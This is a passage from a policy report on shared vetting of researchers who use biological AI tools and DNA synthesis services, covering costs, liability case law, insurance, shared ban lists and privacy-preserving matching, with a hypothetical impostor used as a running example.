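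The formula leaves out Hallam's time. Menon likewise compared the utility's cost with the banks' savings and did not mention what their customers would gain. If sharing saves each researcher two hours of paperwork, with their time valued at $50 an hour, the break-even point at $14.04 a check falls from 35,600 researchers to about 7,800. But the researchers would get that benefit while the providers paid for the scheme, so a scheme whose total benefits exceeded its costs might still fail unless somebody else helped to fund it.

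Evidence about researchers is also less standard. A company has a registration number and an entry in a public register, while Hallam has publications, a grant and a letter from a committee whose procedures may differ from those at another university. Her employment is the closest match to the facts in MyInfo because a single organisation can confirm it, but no register lists legitimate research purposes.

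The greatest difference between banking and biology is the harm that one wrong approval could do. A bank that discovers it has accepted a money launderer can freeze his account, and the authorities may recover some of the money, but revoking a researcher's credential would not stop an epidemic. An error rate that banks tolerate could therefore be much too high for the riskiest biological tools. The greater potential harm also weakens the financial objection, because a shared body that cost more than it saved could still be worthwhile if it caught impostors that separate companies missed.

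Banking offers little evidence on whether shared checks stop more criminals. The operators report members, records and hours saved, but these figures do not show how many criminals a utility stopped. In the speech announcing Singapore's plan, Menon called existing KYC checks costly and "still not all that effective" at detecting tax evasion or money laundering. Sharing such checks could lower their cost without improving detection.

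One practical lesson from banking is that providers should agree on their questions before anyone builds a common system. Swift's registry uses a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, as its main set of questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the synthesis companies could adopt a common form for biosafety and project details even if they never shared a reviewer. Hallam would then at least give the same answers each time.

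They should also do this soon, because companies that have built their own vetting systems, as OpenAI has, will find it harder to justify changing them. Most of the academic groups that host many design tools have no such system, so they could adopt a shared service from the start if they could use it through a simple web page. Requiring every small host to rebuild its login system first would repeat Singapore's mistake with less money available.

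The Association of Banks in Singapore concluded that a new attempt should start smaller and perhaps serve one part of the market. Standard Chartered thinks a specialised utility can suit high-risk customers who need accounts at many banks. In biology, a good first group might be university virologists who order sequences of concern and also want less restricted AI models. They already have biosafety committees, and reviewing their projects costs enough to be worth sharing. There are few of them, so the scheme's reviewers could examine each project properly while the providers found out whether they trusted the results.

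## Who is responsible when a vetted researcher causes harm?

If a vetted researcher poisons people, the victims can sue him, but he will probably be in prison with little money, so they will turn to the organisations that gave him access. As far as is publicly known, no court has decided whether an AI developer, or a body that vets researchers for it, must compensate a vetted user's victims. The best guides are banking's rules on shared customer checks and court cases about hospitals that let dangerous doctors practise.

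### Where the chain can fail

Suppose Keane applies to a shared registry, claiming to do research at Hallam's university. He encloses a forged letter from the biosafety officer, and the registry's reviewer does not call her to confirm it. The registry gives him a credential for protein design, and the host of a design tool accepts it. The host's software soon flags designs unrelated to his stated project, but nobody looks at the flags for three weeks. By then Keane has made a toxin. He poisons 20 people, whose losses come to $10 million.

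The registry and the host both made mistakes here. The table includes two other faults that could have the same result.

| Fault | Who is at fault | Example | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless check | Issuer | The registry accepts Keane's letter without a call | The forgery would have fooled a careful reviewer too |
| Late revocation | Issuer or employer | A university takes weeks to report that a postdoc has left | The university never promised to report it |
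| Acceptance outside the scope | Provider | A synthesis company makes a gene for someone whose credential covers only protein design | The credential was ambiguous |
| Ignored warning signs | Provider | The host leaves Keane's flags unread | Nearly all such flags are false alarms |

The organisations can agree among themselves who will pay, as OpenAI does when it requires an indemnity from a university. But Keane's victims did not sign any such contract, so they could still sue the developer, which would then have to recover the money from the university.

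### The reliance rule in banking

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 17, a bank may rely on a third party to identify a customer, find out who owns the customer, and establish what the account is for. The bank must obtain this information immediately, be able to get the supporting documents on request, and satisfy itself that the third party is supervised and follows the same kind of rules. If the third party makes a mistake, the bank is still ultimately responsible.

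The European Union has put the same principle into a regulation that applies to most of the firms it covers from 10 July 2027. The two firms must have a written agreement, and the one that made the checks must hand over its information within five working days. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must publish guidelines by the same date on who is responsible for what. A companion directive, available from the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires member states to make sure that supervisors can fine firms that break the regulation.

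American bank regulators are more lenient about identity checks. Under rules they adopted in 2003, a bank that relies on another institution's check is not responsible for that institution's failure if the reliance was reasonable and the bank has the required contract and yearly certification.

If AI developers adopted the FATF rule, a credential would spare them from collecting Hallam's documents but leave them responsible for any mistake in the review. They would also have to monitor how she used the model, because the rule lets banks share only the initial checks. The EU regulation lets a bank rely only on a firm that is itself supervised, a condition that would be hard to meet at present because nobody supervises registries of researchers.

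The banking rule also serves only to determine whom a regulator should punish. Keane's victims would want compensation, and would probably have to seek it under general negligence law.

### Negligence, and the surgeon nobody checked

To win a negligence case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her harm as a result. The cases closest to researcher vetting are about hospital credentialing, because a hospital vets independent professionals before letting them use facilities where they could hurt people.

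*Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (1981), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin case, involved a surgeon, Lester Salinsky, who damaged a nerve and an artery while trying to remove a broken pin from James Johnson's hip. The injury permanently paralysed Johnson's thigh muscles. In his application to the hospital, Salinsky had written that no other hospital had ever restricted his privileges (his permission to practise there), and he had left the questions about malpractice insurance blank.

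The hospital admitted that it had checked none of this. If it had called the hospitals he listed, it would have learned that one had stopped him from operating on hips two months before he applied, and that two others had no record of him. Court files would have shown seven malpractice suits. The jury put 80% of the fault on the hospital and 20% on the surgeon, and set the damages at $405,000.

The court upheld the verdict. It held that a hospital owes its patients a duty of reasonable care in choosing its medical staff, and it measured that care by what the average hospital does. Three parts of its reasoning would matter to a vetting scheme:

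- Johnson did not have to prove that the hospital knew Salinsky was incompetent. The law treated the hospital as knowing whatever an ordinary check would have revealed.
- The hospital's governing body could ask a committee to investigate applicants, but it kept the duty to appoint only qualified doctors.
- A hospital does not guarantee that its doctors are competent. If it checks them with reasonable care and still makes a mistake, it is not negligent.

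This rule still applies in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin State Law Library's *Duty of Hospital* (2024), a standard jury instruction on granting and renewing staff privileges, lists *Johnson* among its related cases.

The registry that took Keane's letter at face value looks much like the hospital. The host's position is less clear, since it did check something. In *Mitchell County Hospital Authority v. Joiner* (1972), a Georgia case that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on, a hospital had admitted a doctor to its staff because he had a state licence and other staff doctors recommended him. The Georgia courts held that this was not necessarily enough. If a court took the same view of a researcher credential, a provider that accepted it without further checks could still be negligent.

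The standard of care is what the average provider does. If most developers came to accept credentials from a well-run registry, accepting one would start to look like ordinary care. Early adopters would have less protection because they could not point to an established practice.

The hospital cases are also relevant to warning signs. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an Illinois court upheld a verdict against a hospital that had failed to review a doctor's work while a patient's leg deteriorated inside a plaster cast, even though nurses had noticed the smell. The patient lost the leg below the knee. A tool host whose software had flagged a user for three weeks would similarly find it hard to defend itself by arguing that the user's credential was valid throughout.

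A court might still refuse to extend these cases to AI. A hospital's patients seek and pay for its care, while Keane's victims had no dealings with the host. Keane also committed a crime, whereas Salinsky was incompetent, and courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. On this last point, the victims could reasonably reply that providers vet biologists because they foresee such crimes.

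### Negligent misstatement, and the anaesthetist with good references

A provider that has lost money, for example by paying victims, may want to sue the issuer whose credential misled it. The claim is usually for negligent misstatement (called negligent misrepresentation in American courts), which applies when one person carelessly gives false information and another loses money by relying on it.

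The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), concerned a bank's reference for one of its customers. The House of Lords accepted that a person who gives a reference can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it. The bank escaped liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". An issuer could print a similar disclaimer on every credential, although English courts can now disregard unreasonable disclaimers.

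In *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Louisiana law to references that resembled a portable credential. An anaesthesia practice had dismissed Robert Berry for coming to work impaired, after the hospital it served had investigated his withdrawals of the narcotic Demerol. Sixty-eight days later, two of his former partners wrote letters for a staffing agency to pass on to future employers. One called him an excellent clinician, and the other recommended him highly.

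Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, relied on the letters and took Berry on. It also sent a detailed questionnaire to the Louisiana hospital where he had worked. That hospital answered 13 other requests in full at about the same time, but for Berry it sent only a short letter giving his dates on staff. In November 2002 he was using Demerol again, and a patient who had come in for a 15-minute operation was left in a permanent vegetative state. Kadlec's insurer paid $7.5 million to settle her family's claim, plus about $744,000 in costs.

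Kadlec and its insurer then sued those who had supplied the references. The Fifth Circuit held that the former partners had no general duty to tell Kadlec about the drug use, but once they chose to recommend Berry, they had a duty not to mislead. The court upheld the finding that they were liable. It reversed the judgment against the Louisiana hospital because the hospital had supplied only a list of dates, which was unhelpful but not misleading.

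The ruling suggests several things about credentials:

**Narrow claims are safer for the issuer than praise.** Calling someone a "trusted researcher" is close to calling them an "excellent clinician", and the issuer would have to defend that description if it knew of anything to the contrary. A statement such as "We checked her passport on 4 March" is false only if the check didn't happen as stated.

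**An out-of-date credential status may count as a false statement.** A university that doesn't tell the registry a researcher has left would probably not be liable for its silence unless it had agreed to report departures. But a registry that knows about the departure and still lists the credential as active is arguably making a false statement to every provider. No court has tested this argument.

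**Charging a fee may increase the issuer's duties.** The court found no duty to disclose partly because the referees supplied the references for free and had no financial interest in them. That reason would not apply to a registry that sells its vetting.

The court's reasons for protecting silence also apply to biology. Employers feared defamation claims, had employees' privacy to consider, and would have found it burdensome to work out which negative facts they had to disclose. A university's lawyers might therefore advise it to confirm only Hallam's dates of employment. A shared scheme would need a contract in which universities agree to disclose more.

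Kadlec itself had missed warning signs. Nurses thought Berry looked ill, and two months before the disaster he had given another patient too much morphine. The jury put 17% of the fault on Kadlec, 33% on Berry, 25% on the two former partners together and 25% on the Louisiana hospital. The partners argued that Kadlec's negligence should relieve them of liability. The court disagreed because people who hide a colleague's addiction should expect the next employer to miss the signs. By the same logic, a registry that deceived a host would not be excused because the host had left flags unread. If the registry had only been careless, the unread flags could reduce what the host recovered.

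The relying hospital sued in *Kadlec*, but victims have sometimes been able to sue a referee directly. The Fifth Circuit cites decisions from California, New Mexico and another federal appeals court holding that an employer that gives a misleading reference can be liable when the employee later causes foreseeable physical harm. In the California case, *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a student said that a school official had molested her, and sued the districts that had recommended him without mentioning earlier complaints. That case is probably the most useful precedent for Keane's victims, because it involved deliberate wrongdoing.

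### Proving that the mistake made a difference

Even a careless check may not have caused the harm. In *Ferguson v. Gonyaw* (1975), a Michigan hospital had no record of contacting a neurosurgeon's references. The court found the hospital negligent but held that its negligence had not caused the patient's injuries, because a proper check would have shown that the surgeon was qualified.

The same argument would often help an issuer. Keane forged a letter, so one phone call would have exposed him. But suppose he had been a real researcher with a real project and a clean record, who decided a year after approval to hurt people. A careful reviewer would have approved him too, so a reviewer's carelessness would have made no difference.

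A provider could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its tool. Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. If *p*₀ is the attacker's chance of success without access and *p*₁ is his chance with it, the probability that access made the difference to a successful attack is:

probability of causation = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

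If access raised Keane's chance of success from 10% to 15%, the probability that the attack succeeded because of it is one third, and his victims would lose. If access raised his chance to 25%, the probability is 60%, and they would win. So victims have to show that access more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Courts do not always follow this arithmetic, and some relax the test when several parties were at fault. But victims of an attack that used a language model would struggle to estimate the attacker's chances with and without it, because researchers know little about how much these models help. The best evidence available might be logs held by the provider.

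Causation may be easier to prove against a synthesis company. If it made the gene that the attacker used, the victims can point to the physical DNA.

### Contractual caps and statutory liability

Most certificate authorities, which vouch for websites, limit by contract what they owe to people who rely on their certificates. For the certificates that require the most vetting, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have allowed an authority to cap its liability, though at no less than $2,000 for each person who relies on a certificate. A cap that low makes certificates cheap to issue, but the payment would cover almost none of the $10 million in Keane's case. The cap also binds only those who accept the contract, so a credential issuer could limit what it owes the tool host, but probably not what it owes the people Keane poisoned.

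The EU's eIDAS regulation makes "trust service providers", such as companies that issue digital signature certificates, liable for harm they cause to any person or company by intentionally or negligently failing to meet their obligations under the regulation. Normally the claimant has to prove negligence. But a provider with "qualified" status, which involves audits and official supervision, has to prove that it was not at fault.

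A trust service provider can still limit its liability. If it tells customers in advance how they may use the service, and third parties can see those limits, it is not liable for losses from use beyond them. A clear scope on Hallam's credential could work the same way. If the credential were marked "online protein design only" and a synthesis company accepted it for a gene order, the company would be at fault.

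A 2024 amendment extended eIDAS to electronic statements about a person's attributes, such as professional qualifications, so the regulation might cover a European issuer of researcher credentials. It leaves much of the law on damages to member states, so it is uncertain whether a court would hold such an issuer liable for a poisoning as well as for the financial cost of a bad credential.

### One mistaken approval under three rules

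Legislators or the parties to a scheme could settle these questions in advance. Keane's case shows how the choice would affect behaviour. Assume that one approved user in 100,000 causes $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per user. A call to the biosafety officer costs the registry $5 per user and prevents a fifth of this harm, or $20. Reviewing flags costs the host $30 per user and prevents half of it, or $50. Each precaution is worth its cost, and so is taking both, which costs $35 and reduces the expected harm from $100 to $40.

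| Rule | Who pays for Keane's attack | Does the registry call? | Does the host review flags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer is liable for every mistaken approval | Registry | Yes; $5 saves it $20 | No; $30 saves it nothing |
| The provider is liable for every user it admits | Host | Only if the host insists | Yes; $30 saves it $50 |
| Safe harbour for accepting a valid credential | Registry, because it was careless | Yes | No; it has protection anyway |
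| Safe harbour that also requires the host to review flags | Registry and host | Yes | Yes; $30 keeps its protection |

**If the issuer is liable**, it will refuse too many people. Suppose a registry charges $200 for a review and puts the risk of an independent scientist with unusual evidence at one in 10,000. If approving her has an expected cost of $1,000, the registry would lose money on her, so it would turn her away even if her research were worth far more than that to everyone else.

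**If the provider is liable**, the registry has the opposite incentive, because it collects the fee and bears none of the risk. Providers would learn not to trust it and would go back to checking researchers themselves, so the credential would lose most of its value to Hallam.

A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it takes specified steps. The registry would be liable for careless checks. The host would have a defence if it had records showing that it verified the credential, confirmed its current status and stayed within its scope. This would make providers more willing to accept credentials, but as the third row shows, it would also leave them with no financial reason to monitor what users do afterwards. The host in Keane's case would pay nothing, even though it ignored him for three weeks.

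The version in the last row fixes this by protecting only those who review warning signs promptly. It seems to be the best of these rules for most biological tools. But if an attacker succeeds even though everyone was careful, the victims get nothing from the registry or the host.

American hospitals already have a safe harbour of this kind. A 1986 federal law created a national data bank of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions against doctors. A hospital that relies on the data bank is not liable for doing so unless it knew the information was false. If the hospital fails to check, a court hearing a malpractice case will presume that it knew what the data bank held. Under a similar rule for AI, a court could presume that a provider knew about any revocation on a list it had not downloaded.

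### Who could afford to pay?

Liability influences an organisation only up to the amount it can lose. A non-profit registry with $2 million in assets would face bankruptcy whether Keane's victims claimed $10 million or a failed vaccine laboratory started an epidemic that cost billions. In the example above, its real exposure would be $20 per user instead of $100, so it would take too little care to prevent rare disasters.

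Compulsory insurance would help. The eIDAS regulation requires qualified providers to have sufficient financial resources or suitable liability insurance. Suppose a registry had 5,000 credential holders and the same invented level of risk. Insurance covering a full $10 million claim would cost at least $500,000 a year, or $100 per credential. A $5 million limit would halve this to $50 per credential, still more than three times the cost of the $14.04 human check that IFP cites.

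Insurers might also improve the vetting. They can inspect an issuer's procedures before agreeing to cover it, and after a loss they have a reason to pursue whoever was at fault. Kadlec's insurer joined it in suing the referees. Reinsurers had repaid part of the insurer's loss, but the Fifth Circuit would not let the defendants use that repayment to reduce what they owed.

Insurance will be hardest to buy for the most serious harm, a biological attack, because nobody has good data on how often vetted biologists attack people and commercial policies often exclude such attacks. In the United States, the SAFETY Act may partly solve this. The Department of Homeland Security can approve an anti-terrorism product or service, which limits the seller's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A vetting service could apply for this approval. Victims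 of a large attack would still need government help for losses above the limit.

### Liability for refusing the wrong person

Suppose the registry confuses Hallam with someone on a sanctions list, and she loses a grant because she cannot use the tools she needs. Her legal position would be weak if the registry were a private American company. American businesses can generally choose their customers as long as they do not break discrimination law, and no court is known to have ruled on a wrongful refusal of access to biological AI. She would have a better case if the registry had broken a promise to hear her appeal, or if it were a government agency, which has to follow fair procedures. If the registry passed its mistake on to other providers, she might also have a claim under defamation or data protection law.

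The issuer would become even more cautious, because a mistaken approval could cost it $10 million, whereas it would usually only have to apologize for a mistaken refusal.

Hospitals have faced pressure both to vet doctors and to treat them fairly. When Salinsky applied, he signed a form releasing from liability anyone who gave information about him in good faith and without malice. Wisconsin law entitled licensed doctors to an equal opportunity to obtain privileges and barred hospitals from rejecting a doctor solely because he was an osteopath. The 1986 federal law protects reviewers who turn a doctor away, but generally only if they made a reasonable effort to get the facts and gave him notice and a fair hearing.

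Researcher vetting could use the same bargain. Hallam would sign a release when she applied, and the issuer would be protected from damages claims if it told her why it refused her, let her correct the record, and had a different reviewer decide her appeal by a fixed deadline. This would help most researchers more than a right to sue, because a court might take years to award Hallam the value of her grant, while a prompt correction could save the project.

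## Should providers tell one another whom they have rejected or banned?

Suppose Keane, the impostor with the forged letter, first approaches a synthesis company whose reviewer calls the biosafety officer. The officer has never heard of him, so the company turns him away. He can send the same letter to another company that afternoon, and nobody there will know about the call. If he held a credential, the issuer could revoke it and every provider would find out, but a rejected applicant may have no credential to revoke.

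An impostor refused by one company can try another, which *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls "venue shopping". If each company catches 80% of impostors, one who tries three companies has a 49% chance of getting past at least one. If the first refusal led the other two to refuse him, his chance would fall to 20%, because he would have to succeed at the first attempt.

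An attacker who splits an order among several companies may never receive a refusal. Hopkins points out in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a company cannot currently tell whether a fragment it makes would fit together with fragments made elsewhere.

### From a 2004 proposal to the AI Action Plan

In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse for DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The clearinghouse would have looked for related orders at other companies and alerted the police to suspicious ones.

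The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, encourages its members to notify one another about problem customers, but *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that they rarely do. Seltzer and colleagues add that consortia often lack a system for sharing the necessary data. RAND's 2024 report *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommended a database of orders, and ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked for either a federal database or a platform for sharing reports.

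The White House took up the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan calls on the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to convene government and industry to develop a way for synthesis companies to share data and "screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". This measure doesn't cover AI developers.

There is little public sign of progress. In May 2026, Seltzer and colleagues were still proposing such a network. OSTP's revised screening rules, which could have included one, were due on 1 August 2025, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes them as still pending in March 2026. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require companies to screen for split orders across the industry.

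An American network would also have limited reach. IFP estimates that the United States has 25% of the world's roughly 200 gene synthesis companies and China has 33%. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the two countries can discourage companies from sharing information about suspicious customers.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced a separate agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A report on a threat could presumably describe a particular attacker. However, the Forum's public account of the agreement does not mention a list of banned users or rejected applicants, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would learn that OpenAI had turned Keane away.

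### What a refusal shows

Most refusals are poor evidence of bad intent. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), developed through workshops with the industry, advises companies to decline an order for a sequence of concern whenever they cannot verify the customer's legitimacy. A company that follows this advice will refuse some honest scientists because they have too little documentation.

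Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, explain how this happens. Synthesis companies told them that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-known universities. Some reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving projects, so nobody there can sign the form. A researcher may also share a name with someone on a government watchlist. Many customers asked what they will do with a sequence just write "research purposes".

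Companies also disagree about which sequences are dangerous. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, reports that experts agree on the risk of about 76% of the sequences in a set of screening tests. They dispute 5%, and the rest are too poorly studied to classify. One company might therefore refuse a gene that another would sell to the same customer.

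A shared system should treat the following events differently:

| Event | Example | Tell the authorities? | Warn other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete application | Hallam's biosafety officer is on leave and has not signed | No | No |
| Refusal | A company cannot confirm that a start-up has biosafety oversight | No | No |
| Ban for a broken rule | A user lends a colleague her login | Not usually | Only if she deceived a reviewer or evaded a biosecurity control |
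| Suspected crime | Keane forges a letter to order a toxin gene | Yes, promptly | Yes, once a trained reviewer has confirmed the evidence |

Bans need particular care because people who test safeguards often break rules to do so. IFP's guide describes having a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a coworking space without being asked any questions. If the supplier had noticed and banned the buyers, a shared list could have cut off people who were trying to improve its security.

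Warning other companies about Keane doesn't replace reporting him to the police, who can investigate what he is planning. Even if five companies refuse him, he can look for a sixth. US guidelines encourage synthesis companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI but don't require it or clearly define "suspicious". NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology, says that many companies set their own thresholds so high that they make few reports. It proposes that the government set several reporting tiers, with the lowest perhaps reported automatically.

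### How many innocent researchers would a list catch?

Suppose 100,000 researchers each apply to three companies in a year, and ten of them are attackers, which is probably far too many. Each company wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants and catches 80% of attackers. Assume for now that one company's mistakes have no connection with another's. Then:

innocents per attacker = *H* × [1 − (1 − *f*)³] / (*A* × [1 − (1 − *d*)³])

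Here *H* is the number of honest researchers and *A* is the number of attackers. A company lists an honest applicant with probability *f* and an attacker with probability *d*.

If companies list everyone they refuse, *f* is 2% and *d* is 80%. They could instead have a trained reviewer look at each refusal and list only people who seem to have deceived the company or misused its service. If the reviewer clears 99% of the honest people who were refused, but also half the attackers, *f* falls to 0.02% and *d* to 40%.

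| What companies share | Innocent researchers listed | Attackers listed | Innocents per attacker | Attacker's chance of getting past at least one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 49% |
| Every refusal | 5,880 | 9.9 | 593 | 20% |
| Reviewed cases only | 60 | 7.8 | 8 | 31% |

The last column assumes that companies refuse everyone on the list, so it shows the most that sharing could achieve. Sharing reviewed warnings provides about 60% of the security benefit of sharing every refusal and puts about 1% as many innocent people on the list.

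Even so, someone on the reviewed list has an 88% chance of being innocent. If there were only one attacker among the 100,000 researchers, the list would contain about 77 innocent people for each attacker, or about 5,900 if companies shared every refusal. A company that finds an applicant on the list should therefore check her more closely, but never refuse her automatically.

### Warning systems in other industries

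American banks can warn one another about customers without a central list, under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. A bank that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing can ask another bank about a customer or pass on what it has seen. Both must have registered with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, and must keep the information secure. In return, the law protects them from liability for sharing it, even if they never tell the customer. Several thousand institutions have registered. It is hard to know how often their suspicions are wrong, because a customer who never hears about an exchange cannot correct mistakes in it.

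Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a central fraud database. Its members, including banks, insurers and telephone companies, recorded more than 421,000 cases in 2024. To record someone as a fraudster, a member needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud, and evidence clear enough to take to the police. Normally the member must also have refused or withdrawn a service because of the fraud. An entry can last six years. Members are not supposed to reject anyone because of an entry alone, but people with one often struggle to open a bank account. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, has ordered some banks to remove entries that lacked good enough evidence.

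More than half of the 2024 cases involved identity fraud, in which the person named may be the victim. A biology database would also need to distinguish victims from impostors. If Keane had applied as Ruth Hallam, a careless entry would put her on the list and leave him free to apply under another name.

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, helps technology companies find people who sexually abuse children online. Members share "signals" such as email addresses, usernames and digital fingerprints of known images. By the end of 2024 they had uploaded more than a million signals. A signal is only a lead, and each company is supposed to investigate the account under its own rules before acting. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses with Meta, which then removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. That figure doesn't show how many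 removals were mistakes.

One case suggests how sharing bans could make a mistake more harmful. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. He lost only his Google services, but if every large technology company had acted on Google's decision, he could have lost access to most of the internet's basic services.

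A good rule for biology would combine Cifas's standard of evidence with Lantern's requirement that each company investigate for itself. The legal protection would require new legislation, because section 314(b) covers only financial institutions.

Seltzer and colleagues take as their model a network in which aviation companies share safety data without fear of punishment. It is a good model for studying split orders or counting how often companies refuse a sequence. It fits a warning about Keane less well, because the warning has to identify him, while aviation analysts can find a dangerous approach to an airport without knowing who was flying.

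### The construction blacklist

In February 2009, officials from the UK's data protection regulator searched the office of the Consulting Association, a small business run by Ian Kerr, and found files on 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 building companies had used the files, paying an annual subscription and £2.20 each time they checked a name.

Many of the workers were on file because they belonged to a trade union or had complained about safety. Nobody told them about the files, so they could not correct false rumours or work out why they kept losing jobs. The regulator prosecuted Kerr for failing to register his business under data protection law, and a court fined him £5,000. The companies eventually apologised and, by 2016, had agreed to compensate hundreds of workers.

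A list of dangerous biologists would have a much better purpose, but it could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a virologist publishes evidence that a company's safeguards are weak, and the company bans him for breaking its terms. If it could then add him to a secret list as a "biosecurity concern", its competitors might refuse him too. Each entry should therefore have to name the specific conduct and identify the evidence, which someone outside the submitting company should be able to inspect.

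### What the law allows

A company that wrongly accuses a customer could face a defamation claim. American and English courts generally protect honest warnings to people with a legitimate interest in them, but the protection has limits. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld $350,000 in damages against a credit agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. An employee had misread court records, and the agency had not checked them. As with credentials, it is safer to share a narrow statement of fact than a judgement.

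**Competition law** generally gives companies more freedom to exchange facts than to agree on a response. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court considered a practice much like splitting orders. Builders were signing contracts with several manufacturers for the cement needed on a single job, then taking more than the job required. The manufacturers shared contract details to catch them, and the Court found this lawful.

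An agreement to refuse everyone on a list would be riskier, because it could amount to a boycott. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in principle that lenders could share a register of borrowers, provided, among other conditions, that the market was not highly concentrated. The market for the most capable AI models might not meet that condition, because it has few developers.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, could apply to a common body that collects warnings about individuals and supplies them to its members. The act covers some reports on a person's character or reputation as well as credit, but it is unclear whether it would cover reports used to decide who gets access to tools for professional research. If it did, the body would need reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and would usually have 30 days to investigate a dispute. A company that refused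 Hallam because of a report would have to tell her. These rules would generally not apply to a company that described only its own dealings with her.

A case under this act involved the kind of name confusion that Carter and colleagues describe. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared people's first and last names with the Treasury's list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked 8,185 of them as potential matches. One was Sergio Ramirez, who tried to buy a car but was refused by the dealer. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for TransUnion's careless matching. The Court reasoned that the others had not yet suffered a concrete injury, because the errors about them had stayed in TransUnion's files.

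**EU data protection law** is probably the strictest of the four. A company may be able to justify sharing some warnings as a legitimate interest, but private bodies generally cannot keep records of criminal offences unless EU or national law authorises it. People normally have a right to know that a database holds information about them and to have mistakes corrected. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A "high risk" flag that providers nearly always followed might fall under the same rule.

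### Checking for a match in private

Companies could check for warnings without giving one another their customer lists. The method is called private set intersection. Suppose a design tool's host wants to know whether an applicant is on a synthesis company's warning list. Each has a secret number, *b* for the host and *a* for the company:

1. The host's software turns the applicant's identifier into a number *x*, and sends the company *x*ᵇ.
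2. The company raises this to its own secret power and returns *x*ᵃᵇ. It also sends *y*ᵃ for each person *y* on its list.
3. The host raises each *y*ᵃ to the power *b*, giving *y*ᵃᵇ.
4. If one of these equals *x*ᵃᵇ, the applicant is on the list.

Real systems do this using arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover the original identifiers. The company doesn't learn who applied, and the host learns only whether the applicant matches and how long the list is.

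A dishonest host could still test the names of a rival's scientists one by one, so the system should limit queries and require proof that each person has applied. The system would also miss an impostor who used a different name or spelling. The shared pseudonym proposed earlier for synthesis companies would be harder to change than a name, but it would work only for people who already held a credential.

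Private matching could also hide a warning until two companies had independently refused the same person. Without any case review, this rule would list about 118 innocent researchers and nine attackers in the example above, or 13 innocent researchers for each attacker. But companies often make the same mistakes, and if all three refused the same researchers for using personal email addresses, the list would contain 2,000 innocent people, or 223 for each attacker. Two refusals for the same weak reason should therefore count as one.

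Encryption is more useful for split orders, because the system can check for pieces of a dangerous sequence without anyone having to judge a customer's character. Baum and colleagues suggest that SecureDNA could monitor which pieces customers order from different companies. If someone seemed to be assembling a controlled sequence, the companies could pause the remaining orders and ask for proof of authorisation. If Hallam triggered such a pause, she could show her approval and carry on, and nothing negative would be recorded about her. Hopkins similarly proposes a database run by a third party, in which no company could see another's orders.

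### Expiry, notice and appeal

Old entries would soon outnumber new ones. Suppose every refusal stayed on the list for six years, Cifas's maximum, and the same researchers applied to three companies each year. By the end of the sixth year, the list would include 30% of all honest researchers. If it contained only reviewed cases, it would include about 0.4% of them. An unproven warning could reasonably expire after 90 days unless the company or the police added evidence. Proven deception, such as Keane's forgery, could justify keeping an entry for several years.

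The company should tell the researcher when it lists her and what it says she did. An attacker might learn something from this, but he already knows that the company refused him. If the police need secrecy, they could ask for a delay with a fixed end date.

If a researcher appeals her entry in the shared database, someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. Until it is decided, other companies should see that she disputes the entry. The database also needs to record every company that received the warning, so that if she wins, each of them hears about the correction and has to reconsider any refusal that relied on the warning.

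## Does shared vetting create a single point of failure?

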